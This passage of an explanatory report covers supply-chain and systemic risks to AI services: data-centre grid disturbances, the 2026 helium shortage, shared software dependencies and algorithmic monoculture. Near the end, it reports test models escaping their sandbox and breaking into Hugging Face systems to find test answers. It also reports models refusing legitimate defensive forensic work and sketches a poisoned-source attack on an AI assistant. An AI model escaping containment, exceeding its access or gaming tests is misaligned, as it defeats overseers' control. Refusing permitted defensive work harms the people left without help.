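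Voltage rises too, because lightly loaded lines lose less of it. Grids also use capacitors to support voltage when lines are heavily loaded, and these push it too high when the load disappears. Local voltage reached 7% above normal, and operators disconnected capacitors to bring it down.

NERC judged that neither the rise in frequency nor the rise in voltage was dangerous. It was concerned because planners had prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for the sudden loss of so many customers. Reconnecting too much demand at once could also cause trouble, because it would lower frequency and voltage. NERC therefore recommends that operators agree in advance how fast large sites may reconnect.

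### The larger loss of July 2026

Dominion's territory lost another 1,500 MW or so of load on 17 February 2025, and a much larger amount on 22 July 2026. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives PJM's account of the 2026 event and Dominion's preliminary findings. A wire had pulled out of its metal sleeve on a transmission line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the sleeve overheat. The breakers again worked as designed, and data centres again disconnected from the grid during the attempts to reconnect the line.

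| | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand lost | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Peak frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Return to the grid | Hours later for most | Within 30 minutes |

In 2026 a cascade followed the common-cause failure. Dominion recorded a first loss of 2,970 MW, which raised the voltage. The high voltage then drove another 1,099 MW of data centres onto backup power. These details may change, because the figures do not fully agree. The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, but Dominion's total demand fell by 3,869 MW and PJM's by 3,779 MW. PJM's data also show the full drop almost a minute before the time Dominion gives for the second wave.

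The loss was nearly 4% of PJM's demand and 22% of Dominion's. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that sensors detected voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago. PJM brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes, less than the 30 the standard allows.

How dangerous this was is a matter of judgement. In August PJM said that the grid "did not experience significant reliability impacts". In November, while asking for new rules, PJM (2026) said such events had "posed serious threats to the reliability and safety of the grid". Both could be true, since an event can do no harm and still use up much of the safety margin. The trend is a better reason for concern than either event. The loss grew two and a half times in two years, and PJM expects up to 30,000 MW of large computing sites to be added by 2030 to the roughly 10,000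 MW there now.

### Thousands of chips in step

AI training can also disturb the grid while everything is working normally. During a large training run, thousands of chips each process their own share of the data, then exchange results before any of them starts the next step. Chips use much more power while calculating than while waiting for the exchange. Since they all calculate and wait at the same time, the whole site's power demand rises and falls with each step.

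Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips, each drawing 1,000 watts while calculating and 400 watts while exchanging results, and each phase lasts a second. The chips' total demand then jumps between 100 MW and 40 MW every second. If the same chips were answering unrelated requests, their ups and downs would mostly cancel out. The total would average 70 MW and typically differ from that by only about

300 W × √100,000 ≈ 95,000 W,

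or roughly 0.1 MW. The synchronised swing of 30 MW either side of the average is more than 300 times as large. If the run crashes, nearly all of its demand disappears at once.

Repeated swings in power demand can do more damage than their size suggests. Groups of generators in a large grid naturally oscillate against one another, often with a cycle of one to ten seconds. If a training run's demand rises and falls at the same rate, it can strengthen these oscillations. The two-second cycle in the example falls within that range.

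Engineers can smooth the demand in several ways, each with drawbacks. Software can give waiting chips pointless calculations to do, but holding the example at 100 MW this way would use 43% more electricity. Limiting how fast chips change their power use would slow the training. Batteries or capacitors could absorb power in one phase and return it in the next. They would need to store only about 8 kilowatt-hours, roughly a tenth of an electric car's battery, but would have to deliver 30 MW and switch between charging and discharging every second for weeks. This would strain the equipment, though storage probably wastes the least energy of the three methods.

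NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports significant oscillations from large sites that develop within seconds, leaving almost no time to respond. NERC's May 2026 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), advises planners to find out how fast each site's demand can change and whether the site is used to train models, answer requests or mine cryptocurrency. The alert gives no measurements of the oscillations, so it is hard to judge how close they have come to causing harm.

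### Power shortages and on-site gas

The grid can also run short of power for data centres. PJM called on customers in its demand-reduction programmes to cut about 6,100 MW on 2 July 2026 and about 5,000 MW on 3 July (PJM, 2026). Later that month, its auction for 2028–29 generating capacity fell 6,831 MW short of its requirement, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation*.

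A study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator warned of a reliability crisis by 2030 if data centres keep growing. In the study's worst case, power shortages occur on more than 13 days a year (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*), while grid planners usually aim for one such day in ten years. The worst case is not a forecast, and a shortage on a given day may cut off only some customers for a few hours.

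AI services might keep running through such cuts because data centres have their own generators. How long they could run would depend on the diesel in their tanks and on further deliveries. PJM wants to use this backup capability. It has asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity, to let it cut data centres' supply when capacity is short, according to T&D World's *PJM Board Seeks FERC Approval on Data Center Curtailments*. POWER adds that the plan includes compensation for large customers told to reduce their use.

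Some developers are building gas-fired generators on site, partly to avoid waiting for a grid connection. This protects a site from grid failures only if it can run without the grid, and it makes the site depend on a gas pipeline. Sites can store days' worth of diesel in tanks, but they usually burn gas as it arrives. The same pipeline may also supply the power stations that feed the local grid, so one pipeline fault could cut off both the site's own generation and its grid supply.

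Texas had a failure of this sort during the winter storm of February 2021. Wells and equipment froze, which reduced the gas supply to power stations. The resulting power cuts stopped some of the electrical equipment that produced and moved gas, which reduced the supply further.

Leaving the grid also makes the swings from training harder to handle. A 60 MW swing is about 0.06% of the demand on PJM's grid, where thousands of machines share the effect. On an isolated site with 100 MW of demand, a few turbines would have to absorb the same swing. The site would also need spare turbines to cover breakdowns and maintenance, because it would have no backup power from the grid. On-site gas doesn't make a company independent, but it can be a reasonable choice for one that can't get a grid connection soon.

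### Rules for staying connected

The obvious remedy is a ride-through requirement, which obliges a site to stay connected through a short disturbance or reconnect quickly afterwards. NERC began with advice, issuing a first alert in September 2025, as Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) recounts. The replies showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for these sites. The second alert, in May 2026, set out seven actions, including better computer models of data centres, tests before connection and recorders to capture their behaviour during faults. Grid companies had to report by 3 August on what they were doing, but NERC could not penalise them for ignoring the advice.

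In June, FERC ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or change how they connect loads above 50 MW, according to White & Case. Steptoe's *Accelerating Grid Access for Large Loads* explains that this regional approach avoided a dispute over whether FERC could regulate every such connection directly. FERC told PJM it was concerned that PJM's rules had no ride-through or ramp-rate requirement, the American Public Power Association reports. A ramp-rate requirement would limit how quickly a site's demand may change.

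In July 2026, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) gave NERC until 31 December to file its first mandatory standards for computing sites. The standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM both filed proposals with FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

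| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Ride-through requirement |
|---|---|---|
| NERC's May alert | Issued, but voluntary | No |
| Texas rule | In force since 1 August | Yes |
| NERC's first standards | Before FERC | No, expected in 2027 |
| PJM's proposal | Before FERC, for 16 January 2027 | Yes |

The Texas rule covers both voltage and frequency disturbances, and a NERC working group has proposed it as the starting point for standards elsewhere, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*. PJM's proposed rule would apply to both new and existing sites. Existing sites would have a year to comply from the rule's start or from the day they begin operating, whichever is later. PJM says the rule would have reduced the effects of the July 2026 event if data centres had been following it. The proposal does less about the swings in power demand from AI training, because ramp-rate requirements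 are to come later.

### What riding through would cost

Data-centre operators have good reason to disconnect from the grid early, because switching to batteries has almost no downside for them, while a bad supply can damage equipment or interrupt customers' work. Savalia supports ride-through but lists several drawbacks. Electrical disturbances would reach further into the building, and some power supplies run software that their makers never meant to be adjusted this way. Other sites would need design changes that take years, and some existing sites cannot comply at all.

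Data centres can ride through a voltage dip without exposing their computers to low voltage. Ordinary battery systems already carry the computers through a dip and return them to the grid when it ends, which is close to what the grid needs. In July 2024 most of the lasting harm came from the counting scheme, so changing that setting might have achieved a lot at modest cost. Cooling equipment is harder to protect, because it is also sensitive to voltage and does not always run from the same batteries.

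PJM officials think the sites are too sensitive to disturbances and disconnect too soon. They point to wind and solar farms, which also used to disconnect during minor disturbances before the industry agreed on ride-through guidelines. Cooper (2026), in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, argues that the Texas rule has not slowed construction. The evidence is weak, because Cooper heads a company that develops power infrastructure and the first sites built to the Texas standard were still about to open in November.

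In return, Savalia wants utilities to publish how often and how quickly their breakers reconnect a faulty line, because data centres cannot choose sensible settings without that information. This seems fair, since the 2024 loss came from two protection systems whose owners had never coordinated them. For now, Texas planners who do not know a site's settings assume that it will disconnect if the voltage falls below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it will not reconnect during the simulation. If the operator can prove that the site does better, the planners use a more favourable model.

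The size threshold may leave a gap for groups of smaller sites. NERC's May draft covered sites of 20 MW or more, but the version that passed in October covers only those of 50 MW or more, the same threshold as in PJM's proposal. Thirty 49 MW sites with the same counting scheme would be exempt, yet they could remove 1,470 MW from the grid at once, almost as much as was lost in July 2024.

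## Chip factories and the helium shortage of 2026

A shortage at a chip factory can take months to affect a data centre, whereas a fault on a power line affects one within milliseconds. In March 2026 the war that damaged Amazon's data centres in the Gulf also cut off roughly a third of the world's supply of helium, a gas that chip factories can't easily replace. The factories kept running, although some analysts had predicted rationing and delays to AI chips.

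### From silicon wafer to accelerator

An AI accelerator combines a logic chip, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep the logic chip working. Both are made on thin silicon discs called wafers. Lithography machines project a circuit pattern onto each wafer, etching machines remove material according to the pattern, and other machines add new layers. A factory repeats this cycle many times over roughly three months. In the final step, called advanced packaging, a factory mounts the logic chip and its memory on a shared base.

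Very few companies can do any given step. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML is the only maker of lithography machines that use it. TSMC makes most advanced AI logic chips and does much of the packaging. According to Jackson and Hogg, ASML and TSMC each hold more than 80% of their markets. Nearly all the memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The two South Korean companies together hold about 80% of the HBM market, according to ORF Middle East, a research institute.

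The step with the least capacity limits the output of the whole supply chain. Suppose the industry can make enough logic chips for 100 accelerators a week and enough memory for 80, but can package only 60. It will ship 60, and a new memory factory would not increase that number.

If ASML stopped selling machines, TSMC could keep using the ones it has as long as it could still get parts and servicing, but it could not expand much. If TSMC stopped production, shipments of new accelerators would probably stop within weeks. Helium is an unusual input because logic and memory factories both need it, so a single shortage could cause failures at both steps.

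### What helium does and why it is hard to store

Helium conducts heat well and does not react with other materials. According to TrendForce's *Under Qatar's Shadow* (2026), machines inject it between the wafer and its carrier during etching to remove heat and keep the wafer from warping. Factories also use it to cool lithography equipment, to carry other gases and to find leaks. Neon could replace helium in some of these uses, but a physicist quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) said neon might cost 10,000 times as much.

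Producers get most helium as a by-product of natural gas, often while cooling the gas into liquefied natural gas (LNG). They can't quickly make more when the price rises, and when an LNG plant shuts down, its helium production stops too.

Helium boils at −269 °C, and suppliers ship it overseas as a liquid in insulated containers. Heat slowly leaks in, some of the liquid turns to gas, and the pressure rises. *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility* (Kara, 2026) reports that safety valves start venting helium after 40 to 60 days, and concludes that nobody can stockpile it on a large scale.

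Suppliers can store helium as a gas in underground salt caverns. Petroni and Orru, in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, cite a Moody's analyst's estimate that existing caverns hold more helium than the chip industry uses in a year. Large stocks are therefore possible, but only in a few places, and most chip factories are across an ocean from them.

### The loss of Qatar's supply

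Iran attacked Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas complex, in early March, and Qatar halted LNG production. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, so helium already in containers could not leave the Gulf. More missile strikes on 18 March disabled 17% of Qatar's LNG capacity for up to five years, according to QFC's *Helium under pressure*. Fortune (2026) reported that Qatar's state-owned gas company said the damage would reduce annual helium exports by 14%.

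Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium, so the lasting damage accounts for less than 5% of world supply. The much larger loss occurred because undamaged plants had stopped and ships could not safely use the strait.

These two losses have very different recovery times. In June a source told Reuters that the undamaged LNG units could reach full output within a month (gCaptain, *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month*, 2026). The damaged units could take until mid-2029 to restart, even though repairs are ahead of schedule (Cabral, *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule*, 2026).

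The strait has been the main obstacle. In early November, LNG tankers were leaving Ras Laffan at about half the pre-war rate, according to gCaptain's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026), and attacks on ships continued. Helium exports may not have recovered as much, because helium travels in containers instead of LNG tankers. Marketplace still described about 30% of world helium supply as cut off that month.

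### How long a stock lasts

A shortage stops a factory if the factory's stock runs out before deliveries return. David Simchi-Levi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked with the carmaker Ford to develop measures of how long the stock lasts (time to survive) and how long the supplier takes to resume deliveries (time to recover).

Let *S* be the stock, measured in days of normal use, and let *f* be the share of deliveries that stops. The factory draws *f* days' worth from the stock each day, so it can run for *S*/*f* days. South Korea bought 64.7% of its helium from Qatar in 2025, according to TrendForce. A factory with 90 days' stock that loses 65% of its deliveries can run for

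90 / 0.65 ≈ 138 days.

Now suppose that a fraction *λ* of the remaining stock evaporates each day. The time to survive becomes

(1/*λ*) × ln(1 + *λS*/*f*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. With *λ* at 1%, this is 100 × ln(1 + 0.9/0.65), or about 87 days. At the start, evaporation removes 0.9 days' worth of helium a day, more than the 0.65 that the factory draws.

The next table shows how several responses change the result. The recycling figure comes from Samsung, which projects that extending its reuse system to all production lines would cut its helium use by about 18.6%.

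| Change to the example | Time to survive, no evaporation | With 1% evaporating a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 138 days | 87 days |
| Twice the stock | 277 days | 133 days |
| New suppliers replace half the lost helium | 277 days | 133 days |
| Recycling cuts use by 18.6% | 194 days | 108 days |
| New suppliers and recycling together | 647 days | 201 days |

Doubling the helium stock helps a factory exactly as much as replacing half the lost deliveries. But during a shortage, a factory can't build a bigger stock without finding new deliveries, while every new supply contract makes the existing stock last longer. If recycling cuts helium use by 18.6% and new suppliers replace 72% of the lost helium, the stock never runs out.

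The actual size of the helium stocks is uncertain. TrendForce reported that Samsung and SK Hynix held roughly six months' worth, but Kara estimated that East Asian factories held 60 to 90 days' worth. A government official said South Korea had enough to last through the first half of the year, according to a Reuters report reposted by Climateer Invest (2026). A six-month stock would last 277 days, until early December 2026, if none evaporated, while a 90-day stock with 1% evaporation would have run out in late May.

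### Forecasts and outcomes

In the spring, heise's *Blocked Strait of Hormuz* reported warnings that TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix might struggle to keep production lines running, and that a shortage could force them to favour AI chips over standard ones. QFC expected "meaningful constraints" on chipmaking if the disruption lasted through the summer, and the disruption did last that long.

On 9 June, Kara made the most specific forecast. It said that East Asia's helium stocks were almost gone and that chipmakers would have to ration the gas within 90 days, giving priority to AI servers. It also predicted that delivery times for less important chips would exceed a year in the third quarter and that a shortage of finished AI accelerators would probably follow.

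Other forecasters expected little trouble. Hutcheson (2026), in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect*, written for the research firm TechInsights, predicted that the shortage would most likely be "a nothing burger" for chip sales. Oxford Economics (2026), in *Chip sector has enough helium, for now*, saw no immediate threat to production.

So far, those who expected little disruption have been right. Hutcheson found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or output ten weeks into the shortage (*The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update*). In June TSMC expected no significant impact, and the European chipmakers Infineon and STMicroelectronics said their production was unaffected. In November a chemist told Marketplace that she had not heard of any plant closing. The clearest sign of rationing was at Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota chipmaker, where one of three helium suppliers had restricted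 deliveries.

Chip sales also rose sharply. SK Hynix's third-quarter revenue rose 328% from a year earlier, and sales of its newest HBM grew (Nam, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, 2026). South Korea's chip exports in August were worth 209% more than a year before (The Korea Times, *Korea's August exports jump 68.7% to $98.25 bil. on strong chip demand*, 2026).

However, these figures are weak evidence about output, because memory prices had soared. A country that exported 10% fewer chips at 3.4 times the price would report almost the same increase. Buyers were also short of memory for reasons unrelated to helium. Demand from AI data centres was growing fast, and Kara notes that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. A small loss of production from the helium shortage or a small delay in AI chip deliveries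 would therefore be hard to detect, while a long stoppage at a major factory would be much easier to notice.

### Why the factories kept running

Helium stocks gave companies time, but they can't explain eight months of normal production. TSMC had a little over two months' worth in March. How long this would have lasted depends on how much of Taiwan's helium came from Qatar, and the sources disagree. TrendForce cites about 30%, while *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) gives nearly 88%, but for a broader group of rare gases. Sixty days' stock would last 200 days if Taiwan lost 30% of its supply and 68 days if it lost 88%. Either way, it would have run out by late September, so TSMC must have cut its use or found replacements.

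Replacement supply seems to be the main explanation. Japan's helium imports from Qatar fell 81% in March from a year earlier (Yoshida and Stapczynski, *Japan's helium imports from Qatar drop as war chokes supply*). Iwatani, Japan's top helium supplier, said it had kept supplies to chipmakers stable, partly because it also bought from the United States and held stocks in both countries, according to Zawya. By July, the United States was the largest source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Suppliers also drew on helium stored in caverns, and ORF Middle East notes that a glut in earlier years had left spare supply.

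Chipmakers could get this helium because its price hardly matters to them. The South Korean official said, "Price aside, securing the stock right now is the top priority." GlobalFoundries, a large American chipmaker, expected the shortage to reduce its profit margin by about half a percentage point.

Reports of soaring helium prices can mislead because most buyers have long-term contracts. Spot prices doubled within weeks, but Fortune reports that spot trading normally makes up only about 2% of the market. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, raised its helium prices by an average of more than 30% from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026).

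When chipmakers outbid other helium users, the shortage shifts to those users. The chip industry takes about a quarter of the world's helium. If 30% of supply disappears and chipmakers keep buying their usual amount, everyone else's supply falls by 40%, from 75 of every 100 units originally supplied to 45. Cavern withdrawals would soften this, but hospitals, laboratories and other manufacturers would still bear nearly all of the loss. Kara reports heavy cuts in deliveries to makers of helium-filled hard drives, with prices for large drives up 20% to 50%. Data centres buy many of those drives, so AI companies may have paid for part of the shortage through higher drive prices, though strong demand for storage probably raised prices too.

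Recycling's contribution is harder to estimate. Hutcheson reports that TSMC recovers 80% to 90% of the helium it uses, which greatly reduces what it has to buy. But that system was already running, so it could not offset a new loss of deliveries. Samsung could have saved more helium by extending its own system, though this would have covered less than a third of what South Korea used to buy from Qatar.

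There is also little evidence that factories protected AI chips by diverting helium from other products. Memory makers were already moving capacity to HBM before the war because AI companies paid more for it, and they would have done so even if helium had been plentiful.

Kara's forecast failed mainly because buyers replaced the lost deliveries, though its estimate of stocks may also have been too low. Hutcheson's forecast was right, but the argument for it was weaker than its success suggests. It rested on nine earlier disasters in the chip industry, including one that removed half the world's capacity for a packaging material. A year after each disaster, chip sales were on average within 1% of a five-year moving average centred on the same month. That moving average includes months after the disaster, so a long slump would have lowered it as well as sales. The nine recoveries are also little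 evidence of how the industry would recover from a larger disaster.

### The new dependence on American helium

The replacement supply from the US is also concentrated, as Wang (2026) warned in July in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*. Two of the largest gas companies, Linde and Air Products, each have a storage cavern at Beaumont, Texas. The helium underground is well protected, but the pumps, power lines and roads above are exposed to Gulf coast hurricanes, so a single storm could interrupt supply from both companies' reserves.

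Governments can interrupt supply too. Russia restricted helium exports in April to protect its own users. *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that China followed in July. Each restriction leaves less for other countries and gives them a reason to impose their own. The United States has so far had a strong interest in supplying Asian chipmakers, because its own technology companies buy their chips.

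The US government has smaller helium reserves than it once did. It finished selling the federal helium system to the gas company Messer in 2024 (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). In October 2026 the Energy Department added helium to its list of critical materials, which makes more federal financing available to producers. New plants would take time to build, and if they were all in the United States, they would not reduce Asia's dependence on US helium.

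### If Taiwan stopped producing

The responses that worked for helium would do much less if a war, blockade or earthquake stopped chip production in Taiwan. Helium from Texas can replace helium from Qatar once a supplier has purified it. But before another company's factory can make a chip designed for TSMC's process, engineers have to adapt the design to that factory's process and test the chips, which can take a year or more. The factory would also need spare capacity, and the few that can make advanced chips have little.

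Stockpiling accelerators would also be a poor remedy. Helium is a tiny part of a chipmaker's costs, so holding several months' worth is cheap. A year's supply of accelerators would cost an AI company about as much as its normal purchases for the year, and the chips would lose value in storage as faster ones came out. A company could get scarce chips by outbidding other buyers, but this would not increase the number available.

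In 2021 Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association put Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic capacity at 92%. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that Taiwan has 18% of the world's total chip production capacity, the same as South Korea, but that figure understates the risk to AI because it counts simple chips together with advanced ones. The two organizations estimated that a complete one-year halt at Taiwan's contract chipmakers would cost electronics companies about $490 billion in revenue. Replacing those factories elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion.

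These figures predate the boom in AI spending, so the lost revenue would probably be much higher now. In 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion in its first year, or 10% of world output, and that a blockade would cost about half as much. Besides chips, those totals cover disrupted trade and falling financial markets, so they can't be compared directly with the 2021 estimate.

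Existing AI services would not stop at once. Suppose a company plans to double its number of accelerators every year and 5% of installed chips fail each year. After three years without new chips, it would have 86% of its original accelerators instead of eight times the original number, which is about a ninth of the computing power it expected. The company could probably keep serving its current users, but it would have to abandon most of its growth.

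A distant event could also stop Taiwan's factories by reducing the island's gas supply. QFC notes that Taiwan buys about a third of its LNG from Qatar and generates much of its electricity from gas. Taiwan's required gas reserve is only about eleven days' worth, which would last about 33 days if a third of deliveries stopped, by the same formula as for helium. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz therefore threatened TSMC's electricity sooner than its helium. In June, TSMC said it expected no significant impact, which suggests that Taiwan found other gas.

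New factories abroad have reduced dependence on Taiwan, but unevenly. TSMC's plant in Arizona has made advanced chips since late 2024, and in October 2025 it produced its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. TSMC's factory in Kumamoto, Japan, makes older types of chips, mainly for cars and cameras, and the company planned similar products for its joint factory in Dresden, Germany. These two sites protect carmakers much more than AI companies. In 2024, Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association projected that Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic capacity would fall from 69% in 2022 to 47% in 2032, while the American share would rise from zero to 28%.

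Taiwan's falling share of wafer production can make the supply of AI chips look less dependent on Taiwan than it is. When TSMC's Arizona plant produced its first Blackwell wafer, the company still did its advanced packaging in Taiwan, so American-made wafers had to be shipped there before they could become accelerators. If factories outside Taiwan made 30% of the world's AI logic chips but could package only 10% of the world's total, losing Taiwan would still cut the supply of accelerators by 90%.

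## The same software and the same models in many deployments

Two AI companies that use different clouds, power grids and chip suppliers can still fail at the same moment if both run copies of the same program, even if those copies never communicate. Copies of a model can also make the same mistakes in many organisations at once, even when every machine is working normally.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

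On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. Its software watches for signs of an attack and runs in the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. The update needed 21 items of data, but the software supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing one.

Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed in the CrowdStrike outage, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. But many of the crashed machines belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres, so the disruption was much larger than that percentage would suggest.

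CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. The withdrawal didn't help most machines that had already crashed, because they crashed again each time they started, often before they could download the correction. Staff generally had to start each machine in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Repairing 8.5 million machines at 15 minutes each would take more than two million hours. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Insurance covered only a small part of companies' losses. In November 2025, Cloudflare recovered from a similar fault within hours, partly because the crashing software ran on its own machines.

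Copies of a flawed program fail together only if something triggers the flaw in all of them at about the same time. The defect had been in CrowdStrike's software for months before the update triggered it. Macs and Linux machines were unaffected, as were Windows computers that were switched off during the 78 minutes when the update was available. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of machines first, it would probably have crashed about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases, which give attackers slightly more time before every customer has the latest protection.

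### The packages behind an AI system

AI developers rely heavily on packages, reusable pieces of code that other people write and maintain. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) tried to count them. They listed the jobs that an AI system needs software for, such as preparing data, training a model and answering requests. They then had a language model suggest open-source projects for each job, and kept those whose use in real products they could confirm from a primary source, such as an AI company's engineering blog.

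The resulting 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which are the packages named in their own files. Those packages depend on others in turn, and following the chains to the end gives 11,508 packages. The 48 projects contain about 83 million lines of code, and the packages they depend on add 309 million, or nearly four lines for every line in the projects themselves.

These figures describe a reference collection, and probably no company runs all 48 projects. They show how many places a fault could start, but not how many AI services would share it, because a package counts once whether every AI company uses it or only a single project does. The total is also incomplete. The researchers counted only direct dependencies for projects written in C and C++, and they did not count software that a program needs only while running, such as the drivers for AI chips.

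Of the 83 million lines of code, 51 million belong to general-purpose tools for packaging, deploying and monitoring software. A serious flaw in one of these tools could affect ordinary websites as well as AI services.

LiteLLM lets programmers call models from many companies through one interface, which makes it easier to switch when a provider fails. In early 2026, attackers used a compromised dependency in the system that builds LiteLLM to publish a version that stole passwords and keys from its users' machines. A company that installed LiteLLM to rely less on any one model provider had also made it a shared component for reaching all of its providers' models.

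### Why dependency tools miss a model's behaviour

A package manager installs packages and records the exact version of each one. If an update causes trouble, a developer can usually restore the old system by reinstalling the recorded versions. This works because a given version of a package is always the same code, and because each package lists the others it needs.

AI applications also depend on how a particular model behaves, which a list of software packages does not cover. Suppose a company builds a search tool for its staff. A model turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When somebody asks a question, the same model turns it into numbers too, and the tool returns the documents whose numbers match most closely. If the company replaces the model but keeps the old document numbers, the comparison no longer means anything. The tool then returns the wrong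 documents, even though every package is still a valid version.

Cesarano and Monperrus describe similar hidden links elsewhere. A company's instructions to a model may depend on the answers arriving in a certain format. An adapter, a small file that specialises a large model for one task, works properly only with the exact model it was trained on. If any of these links breaks, the application may produce worse answers without an error message, and monitoring that tracks only speed and crashes will not detect the problem.

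Customers who reach a model over the internet have even less control, because the model company can change the model. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between two versions three months apart. OpenAI offered developers dated versions of GPT-4, so Cesarano and Monperrus overstate the problem when they say that customers had no earlier version to go back to. OpenAI later retired those versions, however. When a company retires a model, every application built around it has to change by the same date, even if the applications share no code.

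*SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), gives a hypothetical example in which an electricity grid operator uses an AI assistant that reads manuals and supplier notices. An attacker alters one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. If several operators' assistants read the same altered source, they could all receive the same bad advice, even though each operator's own equipment was sound.

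### The breach of Hugging Face

Many developers download models and datasets from Hugging Face's public repository. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). The breach lasted from 9 to 13 July (Forlini, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026). The models were looking for answers to the test they were taking. They also got into accounts at four publicly available services.

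Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to public models, datasets or applications, and it checked that its published software was clean. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, rightly warns against reading too much into such findings, since the intruder may have been able to alter a package without doing so.

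Hugging Face fixed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. It advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords for programs, and to check their accounts for unusual activity. It is not known how many users followed this advice, or how many stopped downloading models until the company finished its checks.

The breach is therefore a near miss for the developers who depend on Hugging Face. If the intruder had altered a popular model on the first day, developers could have downloaded it for a week before the company's announcement on 16 July. Developers with an older copy could have found the change by comparing the two files, but the rest would have had to trust Hugging Face's own records.

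It would also have been hard to find everyone affected, because developers adapt, merge and compress models and publish the results under new names. In 2023, researchers found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train image generators. They recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible, but nobody had a complete list of those models.

For its investigation, Hugging Face wanted a model to analyse the record of the attack, which contained real attack commands. It first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, on its own machines. This backup was useful only because its safeguards differed from those of the first two models, since a model with similar safeguards might have refused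 too.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a comparable shock.

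In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can have its own recruiter rank the candidates or use an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives every firm the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

To see what can go wrong, suppose a recruiter and an algorithm each rank three candidates, one excellent and two ordinary. The recruiter ranks the excellent candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The algorithm ranks that candidate first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%.

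If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the excellent candidate whenever that person is first or second on the list, which is 85% of the time. If both use their own recruiters, the first firm succeeds 60% of the time. When it fails, it hires an ordinary candidate, and the second firm's recruiter gets an independent chance to spot the excellent one. That recruiter succeeds 70% of the time: 60% from ranking the excellent candidate first, plus half of the 20% from ranking them second, when the only person ranked higher has already gone. One of the two firms therefore hires the excellent candidate

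60% + 40% × 70% = 88%

of the time. The less accurate recruiters do better together because they make different mistakes.

But neither firm has a reason to keep its recruiter. The table shows one firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate, averaged over going first and going second.

| This firm uses | Other firm uses a recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiter | 44% | 40.5% |
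| The algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

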